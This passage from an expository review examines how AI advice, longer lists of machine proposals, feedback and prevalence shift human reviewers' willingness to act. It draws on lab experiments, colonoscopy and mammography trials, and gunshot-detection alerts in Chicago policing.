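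In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions where accuracy didn't affect pay, people with access to AI were right 9% of the time, and people without it were right 28% of the time.

Putting money at stake made people with access to the AI only a little more cautious. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. With a reminder of these terms at every question, people consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3) and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI, on the same terms, declined 41%. In the last experiment,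 which showed the AI's answer whether or not participants had asked for it, those with money at stake declined only 7% of the questions, although they were right just 14% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Their confidence data also fit a different explanation, that people kept their usual threshold but mistook the AI's answer for strong evidence. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without money at stake was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among those with it. If people had only been asking for less evidence, they should have answered while still feeling unsure, but those with AI felt sure. People may have both lowered their threshold and overrated the answer. The difference matters in practice because people who overrate a machine need accurate information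 about its errors, while people who have lowered their standards may already know about the errors and approve anyway.

The experiments also had no group that received wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so they don't show that AI advice affects people differently from advice from those sources. They don't show how often people would decline if the AI were usually right, either.

### People also reject good advice

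People often reject a machine's advice when it contradicts their own judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

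In signal-detection terms, with correct advice as the signal, the hit rate is 0.34 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, which gives a criterion of about 0.63 and a d' of about 0.43. People were reluctant to change their minds and poor at telling when they should.

These people had formed, or could easily form, their own view, whereas many of those answering the film questions had no idea. That may be why the first group resisted the AI and the second deferred to it. A reviewer who receives a generated candidate has usually never considered the case, like an engineer seeing a suspected flaw for the first time, so she is more like the film-question participants. No study here has tested this explanation directly.

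### Changing what the machine shows

One possible remedy is to show evidence without a verdict. In the puzzle experiment, this was the only kind of help that didn't significantly lower the bar. But the estimated change was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or as large as that of a plain recommendation. People who saw only evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, a difference that adds up to more than five hours over 1,000 candidates. Explanations are a poor substitute, since the group that received them with a recommendation lowered its bar the most.

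McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the machine give a neutral output when its prediction is uncertain. If a "don't know" carries no penalty, the reviewer can use her own judgement in the cases where the machine's advice is least useful. For the same reason, they suggest withholding risk scores in the middle of the range, because a doctor may treat a score of 60% as an instruction to test. Withholding a score loses information, so it helps only when the harm from pressure to comply outweighs the benefit of seeing the score.

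Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, also remove information, but they do so to make people follow the machine more. They asked 149 loan specialists, with 12 years' experience on average, to judge real applications whose outcomes were known. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions:

| Shown alongside the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
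| The AI's estimate of the chance of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the specialists had no useful information about the applicants that it lacked, but they gave too much weight to their own impressions. A specialist who might reject an applicant with an estimate of 55% is more likely to approve if she is told only that the estimate is "above 50%", because it could also be 95%. This message works as a recommendation, and it improved accuracy because the AI was more accurate than the specialists and the cut-off was in the right place. The other two cut-offs did no better than showing the full estimate.

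The same design could do harm on a list of candidate actions. If a machine labels everything above some score "recommended", weak candidates seem more credible because they share a label with strong ones. That is useful if reviewers are rejecting too many candidates, but harmful if they are already approving too many or have information that the machine lacks. An organisation therefore needs to measure whether its reviewers approve or reject too many candidates before it simplifies what they see.

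Berger and colleagues favour having a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In their simulations, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time, compared with the 80% of people who kept their own answer despite its advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

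This is hard to apply to a list that contains only proposals, because reviewers know the machine proposed acting on every case in it. To keep their judgements independent, an organisation would have to mix in cases that the machine had rejected, which would make the list longer.

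## What does a longer list do to the person choosing from it?

A long list can affect a reviewer in ways that no single suggestion on it does. It gives her more to choose from and more to read, and it often contains a smaller share of good candidates. Researchers have mostly studied these changes one at a time, in areas such as hiring, dating and visual search. Some of the changes raise acceptance and others lower it.

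### When proposals add to action

In *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, Horton (2017) tested software that recommended particular workers to some employers with vacancies on an online labour market. The employers could then try to recruit those workers. For technical vacancies, the fill rate was 20% higher among employers who received recommendations than in the control group.

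These extra hires don't seem to have displaced other workers, since Horton found no evidence that employers hired fewer of the people the software hadn't recommended. Quality didn't visibly fall either, as the recruits were statistically indistinguishable from workers whom employers find for themselves. Recommendations worked best for jobs likely to attract few applicants, which suggests that the employers had been short of candidates and could hire more people without lowering their bar.

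However, good hires don't prove that employers kept the same standards. The software picked strong candidates, so even an employer who had become less demanding would have hired good people. To test whether standards fell, an experimenter would have to recommend some weak candidates and see whether employers turned them down.

Making proposals easier to write can produce more of them without leading to more action. Wiles and Horton (2024) ran an experiment that encouraged some employers to let a language model write the first draft of a job post. These employers spent 40% less time writing and were 20% more likely to post the job. Each post drew 5% more applications, but the employers were 18% less likely to hire anyone for a job they had posted. The two changes nearly cancel out (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98), and the total number of hires did not differ between the groups. The draft made it easier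 to announce a job but no easier to interview or pay a worker, so some of the extra posts may have come from employers who were not very keen to hire. Wiles and Horton conclude, though, that the chance of a hire also fell for jobs other than these.

### Attention or persuasion?

A proposal can increase action just by bringing an option to someone's attention. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated this effect from a recommendation's other effects using MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and put them in groups of three with similar predictions. One film in each group, chosen at random, could appear among the site's recommendations. The site could only ask the user to guess how good the second film would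 be, and it did neither for the third.

Asking for a guess made the user think about a film without signalling that the site recommended it. Over about six months, users watched the following shares of each kind of film, in the threes where the site had recommended or asked about at least one:

| | Stricter measure of watching | Looser measure, based on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2% | 1.2% |
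| Could be asked about only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Could be recommended | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Attention alone therefore accounts for between a tenth and nearly half of the total effect, depending on the measure. The rest comes from the recommendation itself.

Information explains some of that remainder. A recommendation made users who had been very unsure about a film more certain, and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It had no such effect on average, because people who already had a firm opinion kept it. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while asking for a guess did not. People who had only lowered their bar would have had no reason to look up details.

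A lower bar may still have played a part. Users were more likely to watch films the site later recommended than other films they had expected to be equally good. They may have learned something in the meantime or become more willing to watch a film of that expected quality, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether people watched more films overall, because every user had films of all three kinds and could have watched a recommended film in place of another.

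### When abundance makes people choosier

Offering people more options can make them less likely to choose any. In *When Choice Is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a food shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams, 30% later bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24.

Later experiments often failed to find this choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons involving 5,036 people and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when options are complex, when the decision is difficult, and when people are unsure what they want or are trying to save effort.

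An engineer with a thousand vulnerability reports meets most of these conditions. But overload makes people put off choosing, and whether that lowers acceptance depends on what happens by default.

People can also become choosier as they go through a list. *A Rejection Mind-Set* (Pronk and Denissen, 2020) reports three studies in which people accepted or rejected pictures of potential partners one after another. The chance that a person accepted a picture fell by 27% on average between the first and the last. People became less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own chances. In the simplest search models, a person's bar stays the same or drops as she works through a list, so the decline in acceptance probably reflects mood or boredom more than strategy.

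The same may not hold for someone who reviews machine proposals. Shoppers usually want one jam and daters one partner, so accepting an option means giving up others. A tax office that can audit every promising return has less reason to hold out for a better one. Daters also have to live with their choices, while the harm from a bad audit falls mostly on the taxpayer.

### When good candidates become rare

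When a machine adds weaker candidates to a list, the good ones become harder to find. In the worked example, the share of good candidates fell from 40% to 10%. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such changes, and for some time their results appeared to conflict.

People doing a visual search for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The tasks included looking for weapons in X-rays of bags and for disease in medical images. In one condition about half the images contained a target, and in the other at most 30% did, usually 2% to 5%.

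When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, measured against how much people differ from one another. Their d', which measures how well they could tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. In some experiments, the share of targets they missed rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.8. The direction of the shift is fairly certain, because Caruso and colleagues predict that future studies will find shifts between 0.1 and 3.5, all above zero.

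In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue end dropped from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students, who saw a constant mix, did not.

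People's idea of blue widened as blue dots became rarer, even when Levari and colleagues told them that blue dots would become less common. It also widened when people were asked to be consistent and the five most consistent were promised $10. When blue dots became more common, it narrowed. Another 48 students, judging computer-generated faces, began to see more of the ambiguous ones as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

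In the last study, 84 students decided whether to allow proposed scientific experiments. As the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students' category of "unethical" widened, and they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. The effect on a reviewer may therefore depend on what she thinks she is looking for. If she is looking for good candidates and they become rare, she may start to accept weaker ones. A reviewer looking for bad candidates may instead become stricter as the machine improves, rejecting some she would once have passed.

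### Feedback can decide which way the bar moves

Participants in many of the search experiments learned after each answer whether they were right, but Levari and colleagues' participants did not. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explained the conflict. Its analysis covered 51 people who judged 600 coloured dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set of 600, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then only 10% were.

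When blue dots became rare, people became stricter about what they called blue if they got feedback and more lenient if they didn't. Their d' hardly changed in either case. The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people who sorted bumpy shapes from rounded ones. People again became stricter with feedback, but they became more lenient without it only if they hadn't already done the round with feedback. Those who had done that round first seemed to carry over its stricter standard.

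Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust how strict they are based on whichever signal they have. Someone without feedback can still notice that she is saying "yes" less often than before, and she may conclude that she has become too strict and start accepting doubtful cases. If she gets feedback, she notices instead that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes stricter.

The reviewer in the worked example would receive both signals. At her old bar, she approves 38% of the short list but only 17% of the long one, so she may feel she is rejecting too much. If she restored her approval rate to 38%, her criterion would fall to about −0.58, and 285 of her 380 actions would be wrong. If she went only halfway back, she would reach the relaxed standard in the original example. If she saw how her actions turned out, she would learn that most were now wrong even at her old bar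 and have good reason to raise it.

A stricter bar is usually the right response when good candidates become rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion rises from 0 to 0.96 as the share of targets falls from 50% to 10%, at the level of skill in the shapes experiment (a d' of about 2.3). So people who became more lenient moved in the wrong direction. Hospitals and airports still worry about the low-prevalence effect because they consider a missed tumour or weapon much worse than a false alarm.

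### Professionals keep their old bar

No official boundary separates blue dots from purple ones, which may make it easy for people's standards to drift. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) used a more realistic task. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, in photographs of blood. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through each round.

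With feedback, both groups became stricter, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Among people who did the round without feedback first, the novices' criterion fell from 0.04 to −0.09 and the professionals' from 0.37 to 0.31. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found a similar pattern in a large online study of skin-lesion images. People became stricter with feedback and showed only a slight, non-significant shift towards leniency without it.

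The professionals' unchanged bar was too lenient for the new mix of cells. Without feedback, they had a d' of about 1.6 when blast cells were rare. If both kinds of error were equally bad, their best criterion would have been about 0.86, but it was actually 0.31 or 0.51, depending on which round they did first.

Telling people how common targets are may help. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment with the same task in which researchers told participants the share of blast cells before each block. Both novices and experts became stricter, even without feedback. Levari and colleagues' warning had no such effect, but it told people only that blue dots would become less common. A reviewer may need a figure, such as "about one in ten of these is good", and an organisation can supply one only if it has checked a sample.

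### Why reviewers often get no feedback

Feedback after every decision is hard to provide outside a laboratory. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper about security professionals who check identity documents, points out that if anyone knew the right answer for each document, no human would need to check it. Likewise, an organisation asks a reviewer to judge a case flagged by a machine because it doesn't yet know whether acting would be right.

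A reviewer may later learn how her decisions turned out, but usually only for some of them. An audit can show that a flagged taxpayer was honest, but if she decides not to audit a return, she may never learn whether it was accurate. She then hears about her false alarms but not her misses, which should make her stricter about which returns she audits. The judges in Kentucky faced the reverse, because only their wrong releases came to light.

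The errors people hear about can be enough to change how readily they act. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for rare cancers in mammograms and received exaggerated reports of how many they had missed. They became too willing to report cancer, the reverse of the usual low-prevalence effect. A reviewer of security alerts who hears about every missed attack but never about wasted investigations could likewise become too willing to investigate.

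Reviewers may also learn about outcomes too late, or in too general a form, for the information to help. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer was associated with larger shifts than no feedback, but summaries after a block of answers were not. All six estimates for block summaries came from one publication, so they are weak evidence against giving reviewers a monthly accuracy report.

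Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest adding a few cases with known answers to the usual workload, so that people can learn immediately whether they judged those cases correctly. This adds work, and nobody knows how well occasional feedback sets the bar. The mix of test cases would probably matter too. In Wolfe's study, a block of mostly negative cases with feedback made people stricter in the next block, and a block with many positive cases made them more lenient. Practice on a list full of good candidates could therefore leave reviewers too lenient for a real list with few.

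### Letting the machine shorten the list

A machine can also help by removing options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to put out before the fire spread further. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and players could choose only among those that scored close enough to the best one.

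The researchers varied how close a tile's score had to be to the AI's top score for the player to be allowed to choose it. With a very narrow margin, the player had to follow the AI, and with the widest one, she could choose any burning tile. Players did best with a fairly narrow margin, about a tenth of the range of scores. On a measure based on how many tiles caught fire, they did about 30% better than people who chose freely and about 2% better than the AI agent alone.

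Most of the benefit came from the AI, which was already much better at the game than people. The extra 2% shows that people still contributed something by choosing among its best options. A worse AI might have hidden the best tile, leaving the player unable to choose it. When a filter wrongly removes a good candidate from a real list, the mistake is also hard to notice because the reviewer never sees that candidate.

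Players had to put out one tile at every step, so the game measured how well they chose, not how much evidence they needed before acting. A shorter list can thus help someone decide *which* action to take without helping her judge whether any is worth taking.

### What raises acceptance and what lowers it

The direction of the effect depends on why the list is longer and on what the reviewer learns as she works through it.

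| Condition | Likely effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates were in short supply before | More action, with no clear change in the bar | Horton |
| The machine recommends an option as well as showing it | More acceptance, partly because people learn something | Aridor and colleagues |
| Proposing gets cheaper but acting does not | More proposals, but not necessarily more action | Wiles and Horton |
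| Options compete, or are hard to compare | Less acceptance, if doing nothing is the default | Choice-overload and dating studies |
| Good candidates become rare, with feedback on every decision | Higher bar | Caruso and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues (2021 and 2025) |
| Good candidates become rare, without feedback | Lower or unchanged bar in judgement tasks | Levari and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues (2021 and 2025) |
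| People hear mainly about misses | Lower bar | Mammogram experiment |

Reviewers of machine proposals often face several of the conditions that favour acceptance. Every item comes recommended, approving one need not rule out approving another, and a longer list often has a smaller share of good candidates. Many reviewers get little feedback. But none of these experiments varied the length of a list of machine proposals and measured the reviewer's bar for accepting one, so the combined effect is a prediction based on separate tasks.

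The evidence gives more reason to expect experienced reviewers to leave their bar unchanged than to lower it. Without feedback, the blood-cell professionals kept roughly the same standard, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners did too. When the list is poor, as in the worked example, failing to raise the bar would be enough to cause harm.

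## What do medical trials show when software marks more things to act on?

Medical trials can show how software affects decisions about real patients, which experiments with puzzles and coloured dots can't. Researchers can randomly assign patients to an examination with or without software that marks candidates, and a doctor decides whether to act on each one. Afterwards, a pathologist examines the tissue, or researchers follow the patient's health to find what the doctor missed. The largest studies are of colonoscopy and mammography, and their results differ.

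### Colonoscopy: more polyps, mostly small ones

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, and usually removes them on the spot. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and many of the rest are harmless. *Computer-assisted detection of colorectal polyps* (D'Aquila, Linhares and colleagues, 2026) describes how detection software analyses each frame of the live video and puts a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Folds in the bowel and leftover debris often trigger false marks, so the doctor has to judge each mark.

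The American College of Physicians, in *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias*, summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy with 36,201 cases. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. The average number of advanced growths they found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, though the share of patients in whom they found at least one rose from 11.5% to 12.7%.

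Doctors also removed more polyps that posed no threat. Hassan and Repici (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, pooled 21 trials and found that doctors removed 0.52 harmless polyps per colonoscopy with the software and 0.34 without it. Combining the two reviews gives a rough picture of the added removals:

| Per 100 colonoscopies | Without software | With software | Added (pooled estimate) |
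|---|---|---|---|
| Adenomas | 78 | 98 | 22 |
| Harmless polyps removed | 34 | 52 | 18 |
| Adenomas as a share of both | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Advanced growths | 15 | 16 | 1 |

About 55% of the 40 added removals were therefore useful if removing any adenoma counts as useful. If only advanced growths count, the share is about 2.5%, and the margin of error runs from zero to about 5%. By either standard, the added removals were less useful than the ones doctors were already making. (These figures leave out serrated polyps, a less common kind that can also become cancerous.)

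The choice of standard matters because most of the extra polyps are tiny. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size During Colonoscopy* (2026) pooled 13 trials and found that the software mainly helped doctors find polyps of 5 mm or less, with minimal effect on larger ones. Nobody yet knows how much cancer is prevented by removing these tiny polyps.

### Weaker effects in routine practice

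Studies of everyday practice show less change than the trials. D'Aquila and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 such studies that found a very small rise in adenoma detection, and another of eight studies that found no significant rise in either adenoma detection or the removal of harmless polyps. The second meta-analysis's best estimates were 0.14 extra adenomas and 0.14 extra harmless polyps per colonoscopy, but the margins of error included both zero and the increases seen in the trials. The software may therefore still have an effect outside trials.

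Experienced doctors may benefit less from the software. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with 914 patients and ten long-practising examiners, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with software and 32.9% without. The difference was not significant.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,356 patients at four hospitals in Taiwan that were already good at finding adenomas. With the software, the average number of adenomas found per patient rose from 1.20 to 1.41, mainly because doctors found more tiny ones. The rate of removing harmless tissue barely changed, at 4.6% with the software and 4.1% without. Doctors in this trial removed every polyp they detected, so the software could add removals only by changing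 what they noticed or what they took to be a polyp. Hsu and colleagues think the doctors were good at recognising false marks.

### Overtreatment without a lower bar

Overtreatment means treating something that would never have harmed the patient. Removing a harmless polyp is a clear example. Removing a tiny adenoma may be another, even though a pathologist confirms the diagnosis and it counts as a success in the trial. Software can thus widen the range of what doctors treat even when every added case fits the official definition of a target.

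Finding an adenoma can also lead to more colonoscopies, because guidelines base the date of the next one partly on how many the doctor finds. In the Taiwanese trial, the share of patients due back within three to five years under US guidelines rose from 7.2% to 10.4%, though the share due back at three years did not change significantly. The guidelines stayed the same, but more patients met the criteria for a three-to-five-year return because the software revealed adenomas that doctors used to miss.

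The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA, 2025) estimated that using the software on 10,000 people would prevent 11 colorectal cancers and two deaths, but lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The evidence for these estimates was so uncertain that the AGA made no recommendation for or against the software.

Other panels reached different conclusions in the same year. D'Aquila and colleagues report that a *British Medical Journal* panel weakly opposed routine use, while an Asia-Pacific group weakly favoured it where the software is available and cost-effective. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) drew on the *British Medical Journal* initiative's evidence but weakly favoured use. Experts can evidently agree on roughly what the software does but disagree about whether the added actions are worthwhile.

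### Mammography: an early failure and a later success

A radiologist who sees something suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can recall the woman for further tests. Software that US regulators first approved in 1998 put an average of up to four marks on each mammogram, nearly all of them false. At seven American facilities that adopted it, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies increased by a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

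These facilities provide the clearest sign of a lower bar in the medical evidence. After the software arrived, the share of women recalled rose from 80.4% to 84.0% among those with cancer and from 9.8% to 12.8% among those without. In signal-detection terms, the radiologists' ability to tell who had cancer (d') stayed at about 2.1, while their bar for recalling a woman (the criterion) fell from 0.22 to 0.07. But this was a before-and-after comparison with few cancers, and the rise from 80.4% to 84.0% could be due to chance. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, was more favourable to this kind of software, concluding that one reader using it could be an alternative to two readers.

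Modern software did much better in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026) that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

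*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the trial, gives the counts behind those rates. The AI group had 1,110 recalls and 338 detected cancers, while the other group, which was almost the same size, had 1,027 recalls and 262 detected cancers. The AI group therefore had 83 more recalls, which included 76 more cancers and only seven more false alarms. About 92% of the added recalls found cancer, compared with 26% of recalls without AI, but the 92% is a net figure because the software may have prevented some false alarms and caused others.

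Even a confirmed cancer doesn't prove that acting on it helped the patient. The 80.5% is the share of known cancers that screening found. The rest are "interval" cancers, diagnosed within about two years after a clear mammogram. A slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble therefore counts as a success. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, and the drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. Most of the other 65 or so probably either would have been found at a later screening or didn't need treatment. We can't yet tell from the trial how many were of each kind.

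The types of cancer detected are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts and a major source of worry about overtreatment. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

### Watching radiologists change their minds

Unlike the Swedish trial, a German study recorded what radiologists decided just before the software alerted them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women. The radiologist first read each mammogram without the software's marks. If she judged it normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider.

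Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases (48%). These cases led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) resulted in a cancer diagnosis, more than twice the usual share. Some of these recalls might have happened anyway, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram.

The software also labelled 59% of the mammograms in the AI group "normal". After statistical adjustment, the recall rate was no higher with AI (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3), while cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000. More than half of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, so overtreatment is a greater concern here than in Sweden. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had already labelled normal, so the results needed adjustment.

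### Why the results differ

The quality of the marks explains much of the difference between old and new mammography software. In the Swedish trial, the software gave its highest warning to only 1.2% of mammograms, and radiologists recalled 38.9% of the women in that group. They rejected most of the software's strongest warnings even though their instructions were to recall every woman in the group unless the warning was an obvious false alarm.

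Acting on a mark is also much easier during a colonoscopy than after a mammogram. The doctor already has her instruments in place, and Hassan and Repici found that the software added less than half a minute to the average inspection. If she leaves a doubtful polyp that proves to be an adenoma, removing it later will take another colonoscopy, so she has good reason to remove it on weak evidence. Recalling a woman after a mammogram means more appointments and tests, and in Germany a group of radiologists must first agree to it. That group turned down about half the cases where a radiologist had accepted an alert. But recalls were burdensome in America too, and they still rose with the older software, so the effort involved doesn't reliably stop doctors from acting on bad marks.

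Mammography software can also remove candidates. The German "normal" label gave radiologists a reason to leave a case alone, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may have reduced false alarms through automation bias. In Sweden, most mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two, so fewer people could raise a false suspicion. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that recalls in Denmark's national programme fell by about a fifth with AI, even as cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Basic colonoscopy software only adds marks, but D'Aquila and colleagues describe newer systems that also predict whether a polyp is harmless, which could help doctors leave more harmless polyps in place.

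### More marks or a lower bar?

A doctor who removes more polyps may be noticing more of them, or she may be more willing to remove the ones she notices. The pooled colonoscopy results can't distinguish between these explanations because they include the polyps doctors removed but not the ones they considered and left, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. Adenomas made up a lower share of the added removals, which could be because doctors became more willing to remove polyps or because the software revealed tiny ones, if those are more often harmless.

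Doctors in most of these trials also knew when they were using the software, which may have made them more thorough. That can't fully explain the increase in detection, because D'Aquila and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in China in which adenoma detection still rose from 28% to 34%.

Even the apparent drop in the bar at the American mammography facilities has another explanation. The criterion there describes decisions about whole mammograms, but a radiologist judges individual spots. Suppose the software drew her attention to four extra spots on each healthy mammogram, and she applied her usual standard to each. Recalling patients for fewer than one in 100 of those spots would be enough to account for the entire rise in false alarms. Her bar for a mammogram would then seem to have fallen without any change in how she judged spots.

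The false-alarm rate in Sweden could have stayed steady even if radiologists changed their bar for recalling women. Hernström and colleagues explain that the trial showed radiologists the risk scores to make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and less likely to miss cancer in high-risk women. If this worked, the bar rose for low-risk women and fell for high-risk women, and the two changes could cancel out in the total. Such a shift would be sensible, because a weak sign of cancer is more likely to be cancer in a high-risk woman.

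The German alerts come closest to isolating the software's influence, since the same radiologist judged the same mammogram before and after each alert. But each alert both pointed to a spot and marked it as suspicious. A radiologist who changed her mind may have noticed a spot she had overlooked, or accepted the software's judgment of a spot she had already dismissed. To tell which happened, researchers would need a comparison like the one in the MovieLens experiment, which drew people's attention to some films without recommending them.

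## Do automated alerts and risk scores make police and child-protection workers intervene more?

In the medical trials, software marked spots on patients whom doctors were already examining. Some police technology opens cases that nobody has reported, while child-protection software usually scores reports that people have phoned in. Gunshot detectors have sent police out far more often, which has taken officers away from other emergency calls. Risk scores have mostly changed which families officials investigate, with little effect on how many.

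### From a loud noise to a police dispatch

ShotSpotter is a gunshot-detection system that uses microphones on buildings and streetlights in more than 150 cities. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, describes how a noise leads to a police visit. An algorithm picks out sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from, using the time and angle at which they reached several sensors. A company employee then listens to the recording. If the employee thinks it was gunfire, an alert appears in a police support centre, where an analyst reports it to the city's emergency dispatchers. The dispatchers send officers to look for victims, suspects and evidence.

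Chicago gives these alerts the same top priority as a 911 call about a threat to someone's life. The company that sells the alerts therefore does the main check on the evidence, and dispatchers send officers by default once they receive an alert.

Most gunshot-sensor alerts point police to possible incidents that residents would not have reported. Research cited by the Inspector General found that residents of Washington, D.C., called 911 about only 12% of gunfire incidents. In St. Louis, the sensors replaced some human reports. Residents' calls about gunshots fell by about 30% after the sensors arrived, but total police responses to gunshots rose by 80%.

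Chicago installed gunfire sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) uses the staggered timing to study the effect on other police work. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, the sensors led to about 70 dispatches a day, which roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. Each dispatch took about 20 minutes and usually involved three or more officers, for a total of about 75 officer-hours a day.

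About 2.2% of these visits led to an arrest, compared with 3.5% of gun-related 911 calls in the same districts before the sensors were installed. The Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. Alerts may still help police reach a victim or deter a later crime, which the arrest and evidence rates don't measure. One would also expect a smaller share of visits to lead to arrests or evidence when police have more reports to check, even if nobody's standards had changed.

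### The calls that had to wait

To measure the effect on other work, Topper and Ferrazares compared the change in response times in districts that had received sensors with the change in districts that hadn't. For urgent 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In the 2024 draft, which covers all urgent calls, dispatchers took about one minute longer to send an officer, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later.

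Dispatch slowed by 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. During the day shift, when there were few alerts, arrival times barely changed. Each additional alert in a district added about six seconds to the average dispatch time that day and eight seconds to the average arrival time. Other changes in those districts, such as the police support centres that opened at around the same time, would not easily explain this pattern.

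The evidence on delays is incomplete because officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of calls. When Topper and Ferrazares left out the districts that never received sensors, which removed about half their data, the estimates still pointed to delays but were no longer statistically significant.

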